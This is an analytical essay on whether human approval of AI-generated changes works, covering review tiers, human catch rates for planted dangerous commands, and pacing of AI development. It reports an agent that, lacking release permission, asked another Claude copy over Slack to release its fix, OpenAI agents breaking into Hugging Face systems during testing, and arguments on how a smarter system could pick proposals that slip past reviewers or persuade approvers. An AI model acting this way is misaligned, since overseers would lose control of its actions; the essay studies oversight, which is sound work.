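paddo looked at 51 occasions when a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let one user read another's files. The figures are rough, because twelve of the 29 came from a single large pull request and in some cases the code had changed between the two reviews. paddo also didn't compare the results with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. But in a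 separate test, Claude Opus failed the same two checks in all four attempts at one task, while Google's Gemini passed them every time.

Clinton argues that Anthropic's reviewing agents do not share blind spots, because each has a narrow task and its own context. This separation probably prevents some errors, since an agent looking only for security holes is less likely to be distracted by style. But if the agents all run on one model, they can still share blind spots, because dividing up the work can't give them knowledge the model lacks.

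Using a second company's model is a better answer, and it is cheap, but about a quarter of the second models' findings in paddo's records were wrong, so someone or something had to check them. The Claude Code team also turns past incidents into tests for its reviewer, and rejects any change to the reviewer's model, prompts or tools that does not improve its score. This is a sensible safeguard, because one bad change to the reviewer could weaken every later review. But the tests cover only failures that people already know about, so people still need to check a sample of the changes the reviewer approves.

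Developers also choose to accept some misses. OpenAI let its code reviewer find slightly fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many.

### Who sets the tiers and labels the changes

In Claude Approvals, customers decide which changes need no human approval by writing a policy file that sets the number of approvers for each part of their code. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest one counts. The system reads the policy from the main version of the code, so a pull request cannot relax the rule that applies to it.

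Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists several ways that mistakes in the settings can still leave a change without a second reader. If a policy requires one person, the author can be that person. Claude's approval can also satisfy a separate GitHub rule that the customer may have meant for people, and a badly written policy can let Claude approve code that nothing has reviewed.

Companies also have a reason to relax the tiers over time. Meta's RADAR system estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident and can release low-risk ones automatically. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that moving the cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk increased the automated share to about 60%, while the safety measures held. But a percentile only ranks changes against one another, so if all changes became more dangerous and Meta ranked them afresh, the same share would still fall below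 the cut-off.

Supporters of tiers can reply that human reviewers make similar choices every day when they decide which changes to skim, without recording the cut-off they used. A company can at least compare a written cut-off with later incidents and tighten it.

An author in a hurry also has a reason to describe a change as minor, or to split it into pieces that each look harmless. The best defence is not to let the author classify the change. Auto mode's classifier, for example, assesses commands by what they would do, treats a chain of commands as one action, and checks any script the agent has written before the agent can run it. Pre-approved plans offer less protection, because the manufacturer usually decides whether a change fits the plan, and a regulator may see the records only much later.

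Honest mistakes are harder to prevent. The word limit that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 was a single line, and a classifier built to detect dangerous code might well have put it in the lowest risk tier. If every system-prompt change had required human review, a person would have read it, but they would also have seen several weeks of good test results and might also have approved it.

An agent can also get around a review tier by asking another agent for help. At Anthropic, one agent investigates faults and can write a fix but has no permission to release it. After a model upgrade, it contacted another copy of Claude over Slack, on its own initiative, and asked it to release the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that security teams should limit what an agent can reach and do, including through other agents, rather than rely on its instructions.

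## The case that approval is the wrong place for the safeguard

The positions so far all rely on a person to approve or reject changes, whether every change or only the riskiest few. Some critics think this approval cannot provide the safety people expect from it. Researchers in psychology, anthropology and law have long argued that a human in the loop often gives false assurance. Other critics, now including several heads of AI companies, want to limit how fast or how far AI development goes, so that safety depends less on what anyone approves.

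### A task that people cannot do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated the work because they considered operators unreliable, then left the operators to do whatever the designers could not automate. Usually that meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly:

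- Even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
- Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only watched a process for years may handle it like a beginner.
- Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- A computer may weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can follow. The operator cannot check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

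The last problem is the most serious for approval. If an organisation uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the job, it is unclear on what grounds a human should overrule the computer. Bainbridge called the human's task impossible.

Bainbridge's argument also counts against sending only the riskiest changes to people. Engineers who review only the hardest cases get less practice reading code than those who review everything. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. She suggested simulators and regular periods of manual control. A software team could do the same by having its engineers write and review some code unaided, though this would use up some of the time that agents save.

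Bainbridge did not measure how often approvers miss things. Someone reviewing a change to an AI system also usually has more time than a plant operator in an emergency, and can run tests or ask a colleague. The comparison is closer for someone who approves an agent's commands one after another all day.

### Who takes the blame

An approver who can't prevent a failure may still be held responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

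One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed whether the control system had sent a valve the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, the operators misjudged the state of the reactor, and much of the blame fell on them.

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. They also found that Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software drove. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors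 decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Approval records for AI could have the same effect. Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. If an approved command had deleted a company's database, the log would have recorded that a person approved it, and Claude Code's developer would have had less reason to redesign the stream of requests. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that blame can shift in this way but not how often it does.

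### What the person is there to do

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated decision without deciding what the person is for. A badly designed combination of person and machine can have the weaknesses of both, even though lawmakers assume that each will make up for the other's. For example, the machine may be unable to recognise an unusual case, and the person may have stopped looking for one.

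Crootof and colleagues distinguish several roles for a person working with a machine. The person may correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for the decision, carry legal liability, or treat those affected with a dignity that a machine cannot offer. The person may also just slow the process down or preserve a human job. Each role needs different conditions. Correcting errors takes expertise, time and independent information, while someone who hears a complaint needs the power to change the result. Crootof and colleagues want the law to state the person's role and regulate the person and machine together, as it does for railways and nuclear reactors.

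An approver who catches nothing may still serve another role on their list. For example, someone refused a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear the objection, even if that person rarely overturns the computer's decision. But a company that counts such a person as protection against bad changes has confused hearing objections with catching errors.

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). They included laws, proposed laws and official guidance from several countries. He found three approaches:

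- Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a computer. An agency can satisfy them by having an official glance at each result.
- Others emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a secret commercial formula's prediction of reoffending, on the condition that the score didn't determine the sentence.
- The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, for example by someone who understands the system and has authority to overrule it.

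Green concluded from the research, including experiments on automation bias, that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the assurance that a person will catch mistakes makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for them.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show with evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after a democratic process had approved it. An agency whose staff could not spot the algorithm's errors in a trial could no longer cite their oversight as a safeguard.

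Green therefore rejects approval of individual decisions as the main protection but keeps approval of the system. His proposal is a form of change approval, carried out rarely and in depth, which suits an algorithm that an agency buys once and uses for years. Anthropic changes Claude Code far more often than any public body could hold a review, so an institution would have to approve a range of permitted changes, as the FDA does with change plans for medical devices.

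### Slowing development instead

If one use of an approver is to slow changes down, a company or government could do that directly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They warned that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. In a comment published with the statement, the AI researcher Shengjia Zhao wrote that the leading companies would soon have AI more intelligent than the most capable humans by nearly any measure.

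In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he said Anthropic had moved the main training run of its next model from November to January and would postpone it again if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

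Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks AI may soon be capable of.

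Unlike a reviewer, a waiting period works even if nobody notices anything wrong. Its effect depends on how research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

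| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
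| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The training delay achieves little because Anthropic's other research continues. The waits achieve more because they repeat with each new generation. If six more generations separated today's models from superintelligence, and all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. The estimate of 37 days is lower partly because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

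Lifland gives medians with wide uncertainty and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The estimates for the waits assume that companies observe them throughout the acceleration, and the estimate for the longer wait also assumes that companies apply it to every small improvement. All the figures come from one model, so their agreement doesn't confirm them.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since a delay may use up much of a company's lead and still give the world only a few more days to prepare. Outsiders also have trouble checking what the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of training and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an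 employee would probably expose such a deception.

Critics who want a longer halt find these measures far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Its plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

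### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had stopped some of its own work a few months earlier. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Separately, early tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

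On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on Astra. By 18 August it had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

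These pauses are better evidence than a promise, because OpenAI had set a limit in advance and then stopped work when a model seemed to reach it. But OpenAI itself wrote the limit, ran the tests and decided when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that Anthropic once made a similar commitment to pause and withdrew it in February 2026.

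### When a system outthinks its approvers

The most far-reaching objection to approval is that it may not work when an AI is much more intelligent than its reviewers. Reviewers protect people only by refusing harmful proposals, which they must first recognise, either from their own knowledge or from evidence that the system cannot shape. With such a system, their own knowledge is of little use, and the system may also produce most of the evidence. If its aims differ from theirs, it can choose proposals that they will accept.

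The ability to choose matters a great deal. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful changes, and a system can draft k harmful changes that all serve its purpose. If the system can predict the reviewer's answers, and the chances of catching each draft are independent, the probability that it finds one that will pass is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

With 20 drafts, the chance that at least one would pass review is about 88%. The reviewer is as careful as before but sees only the draft that will get through. A second reviewer helps less than they would against honest mistakes, because the system can look for a draft that passes both.

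A system might also persuade its approver. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with two people who had said that nothing could make them release it, and both released it. In three later games for more money, he won one and lost two. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so the games show only that some determined people change their minds.

*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that systems which continually rewrite their own algorithms may become impossible for operators to understand. If that happens, approvers won't be able to understand the changes they are asked to approve.

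Defenders of approval can partly answer this objection, because checking is often easier than inventing. A person who cannot follow a long mathematical proof can rely on a small program that verifies each step. But a proof can only establish a property that somebody has stated exactly, and nobody has an exact statement of "this change will not make the model disloyal". People could also refuse any change they don't understand. That would be safe, but it would give up much of what a more intelligent system could offer, and competitors might not do the same.

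This objection is more urgent the sooner such systems arrive. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The objection is much weaker for present systems that make ordinary mistakes.

### Whether pacing avoids the problem

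Even if development slows, someone still has to give approval. Someone at Anthropic has to decide in January whether security is good enough to start training, and someone at OpenAI has to decide when its largest run may resume. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, a power that bills before the US Congress would create. Lifland agrees but expects disputes over these judgments, because the science of assessing such risks is immature.

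Even a fixed waiting period involves such decisions. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of a model's weights, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or cancel the permission. The rule covers only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The developer first judges whether a model meets that threshold and faces a penalty for getting it wrong.

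Still, decisions such as whether to start a training run are rare enough that a board or agency can spend weeks on each and consult people who disagree, whereas a person who approves thousands of actions has seconds for each. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could check compliance with a cap without judging whether a model is safe, though somebody would still have to set the cap and decide when to raise it.

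Both Green's reviews and government limits on development depend on slow institutions. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A waiting period is partly meant to slow things down. Delay does more harm when a developer urgently needs permission to repair a dangerous model, so annawang includes the emergency exception.

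Powerful companies can also capture institutions, so that a regulator serves the industry it supervises. Under Green's scheme, an agency that wants an algorithm would write its own justification, perhaps with the vendor's help. A slowdown could also protect whichever company is ahead when it begins. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules for its own benefit. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine, and that there was "zero chance" of one because rivals such as Elon Musk would never agree.

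Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have since called for pacing too, though calling for a slowdown is much easier than accepting one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can slow down and keep its lead, because its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a research lead of a few months. Lifland thinks the slowdown would have to last many years, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

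Supporters of approval can also reply that a flawed check is better than none. Suppose 10% of proposed changes are harmful and a reviewer catches a fifth of them. The share of proposals that are harmful and get through falls from 10% to 8%. Green's argument is that the reviewer's presence changes what people propose. If the team relies on the reviewer and tests its work less carefully, the harmful share may rise. With a harmful share q and a catch rate d, review makes matters worse when

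q(1 − d) > 10%

That happens once q exceeds 12.5% at d = 0.2, or 50% at d = 0.8. A weak reviewer can therefore do harm if people become only slightly more careless, while a good one is worth having even if they become much more careless.

### What would count against each side

By Green's own standard, he would have to accept human oversight as a safeguard if an agency showed in realistic trials that its staff reliably caught an algorithm's mistakes. The trials should run for months to capture the decline in attention and skill that Bainbridge described, and they should compare teams with and without reviewers to see whether the reviewed teams take more risks. Defenders of approval should stop treating it as a main safeguard if reviewers in these trials miss most of the harmful changes that researchers plant, or if reviewed teams release more harmful changes than teams without reviewers.

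Researchers could test the argument from superior intelligence by having weaker reviewers examine sabotage by increasingly capable models. It would count against the argument if reviewers kept catching the same share of sabotage as the capability gap widened, and a steep fall in that share would support it. But no result on present models could fully refute the argument, because a proponent could always say that a far more intelligent system would have behaved well during the test.

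Supporters of pacing should change their minds if the time they gain does not improve safety. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, while the AI Futures Project wants to hold back dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. Neither has named a measurement that would show whether AI can be built safely. Anthropic could make its January decision a real test by first publishing the security and alignment results it requires, then letting its outside evaluators report whether it met them.

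## Can people recognise a bad change when asked to approve it?

Researchers can measure the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that approvers refuse, by planting harmful proposals among ordinary ones. In most of these experiments, approvers have judged single actions by an agent, such as running a command, and in some they have judged code. There is much less evidence about changes to a model itself.

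### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier with human approvers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. They worked in an environment built for the study, with Claude Code's usual permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

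The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
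| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As Willison pointed out, auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. The testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands, so allowing either the tester or the classifier to stop a command would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in a session. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned when each tester saw the command.

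In the earlier example, proposing a change was worth 9 − 10(1 − d), where d is the catch rate. That comes to 0.36 at a catch rate of 13.6%, but −0.5 at 5%, which is worse than making no change.

The study's design limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. The testers had no stake in the code, and people guarding their own company's database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful, and real dangers are often less obvious than the planted commands. With one trial per person, the study can estimate the average to within about two percentage points, but it cannot show whether some people are consistently good reviewers. Someone who refused every request would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests.

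Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to support a decision about that product. Another team should repeat the experiment, ideally with developers working on their own projects. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that they would probably still find a large one, but the human figure could change a good deal.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same report. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so that figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Users evidently give more thought to the plans that Claude presents before starting work, since they reject 39% of them. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misreads the request, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

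Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

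Time pressure is one reason people may fail to recognise a bad change. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 interview study, one software practitioner admitted they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval than in auto mode, but this is weaker evidence than its experiment. The comparison covered only accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a grade of 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database.

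Users chose their own mode, so the comparison is not randomised. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The harmful shares of flagged sessions would then be the reported 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous.

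### Why people miss rare dangers

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%.

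*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted far more evidence before reporting one (g = −1.80, a difference measured in standard deviations). Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may overstate the shift. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ significantly from novices.

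A simple model shows how a reviewer can miss more dangers without becoming any worse at judging them. Suppose each command gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which we can score. Harmless commands score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses anything above a threshold t. If a share p of commands is harmful, and missing one is r times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold that minimises the total cost of mistakes is

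t = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p) / (p × r)]

| Harmful share p | Relative cost of a miss r | Threshold t | Harmful commands missed | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |

In the third row, nearly everything that looks slightly suspicious is harmless, so a reviewer who wants to make few mistakes approves almost all of it. In the last row, a reviewer who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm catches 84% of the dangerous commands but also refuses about one harmless command in six, which few developers would tolerate for long.

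Attention also affects whether people spot rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering.

Reading a shell command is different from searching a picture, so these results only suggest why Claude Code's testers did badly. Anthropic did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared, which would have tested the explanation directly.

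### Automation bias and overridden alerts

People may also approve something because they trust the machine that proposed it. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated this tendency, called automation bias, in a 1999 flight simulation. Some participants had a computer that alerted them to events on their instruments, and others had only the instruments. When the computer missed an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the instruments. Some also followed the computer's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

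Expertise reduces the tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

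Whether a person and an AI system do better together depends partly on which is better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

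In one of those experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When classifying birds in the same experiment, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to overrule the AI.

The scores in Anthropic's experiment suggest that recognising dangerous commands is similar to the hotel review task. But in nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, the person made the final decision and could replace the AI's right answer with a wrong one. A company can avoid that by letting either the person or the classifier stop a command, but this will cause more false alarms.

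Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and reached a more hopeful view. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition in which participants learned the right answer afterwards. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), although the estimate was uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result.

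Results in medicine also look better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits from combining people with AI. However, the studies usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes.

Doctors also often dismiss warnings. Hospital software alerts them when a prescription might be dangerous, and Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues judged in 2014 that about half of the overrides they examined were appropriate. But repeated reminders seem to make doctors less responsive. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that doctors became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

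Making an alert harder to dismiss can lead people to heed it more often, but it can also delay necessary actions. In a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, some clinicians received an alert that almost completely blocked a dangerous combination of the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic. These clinicians dropped the order after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the other group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A company that made its approval gate equally strict would need a quick way to let urgent repairs through.

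### Code written by agents

Someone reviewing code has more to examine than someone approving a single command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a fault that the tests missed in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

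Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results, or 39%. Confidence was a poor guide to success, as people rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault. Time spent was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

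A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, but the pattern is worrying because reviewers may see hundreds of sound changes between two bad ones.

Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without a close look. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving actions this way was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents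 (70%) than among those who did not (43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they might need to do because heavier users may both hear about more incidents and receive more requests.

Detection is even harder when someone has turned the agent against its user. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed the deception.

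### What improves detection

#### Fewer and larger decisions

The best direct test offers little evidence that asking people for approval less often helps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond its instructions.

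People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. A second group decided on only 10, because a model had already let eight necessary actions through. Those 10 included all seven excessive actions, so most of the requests should have been refused, but the group blocked only 53.9% of the excessive ones. A third group wrote rules in advance, which reduced the average number of requests to 10.9, but their block rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

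Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts could still help someone who would otherwise face hundreds. Some of the excessive actions were also fairly harmless. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, for example. But the study shows that a good filter does not by itself make people refuse the requests they still see.

Approving a plan instead of each command would reduce the number of decisions and give people something more meaningful to judge. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. However, Anthropic has not published a test of whether they notice dangers deliberately planted in plans. An agent can also depart from a harmless plan once it starts work.

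#### Better information

Showing people more of the relevant facts measurably helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that looked harmless without their history. For example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor after filling the file with raw invoices that the user had said not to share. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

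| What the volunteers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

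Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. Only 20 people used each display, and harmful requests were far more common than in ordinary work.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) found in a controlled study that a visual record of an AI agent's steps helped people locate errors. But the redesigned record in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. A company testing a new approval screen should therefore count the errors users catch and not rely on users' own sense of how well they did.

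#### Planted test cases

Planting known dangers among the cases raises the share that deserve refusal. In the model above, raising that share from 1% to 10% would cut the share of dangers missed from 90% to 54%. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

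The planted cases have to resemble the real ones. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection rose by about half a standard deviation for the kind planted often and by about half as much for the kind planted rarely. Without feedback, detection of the rarely planted kind did not improve. Planting crude deletion commands might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a subtle leak of private data.

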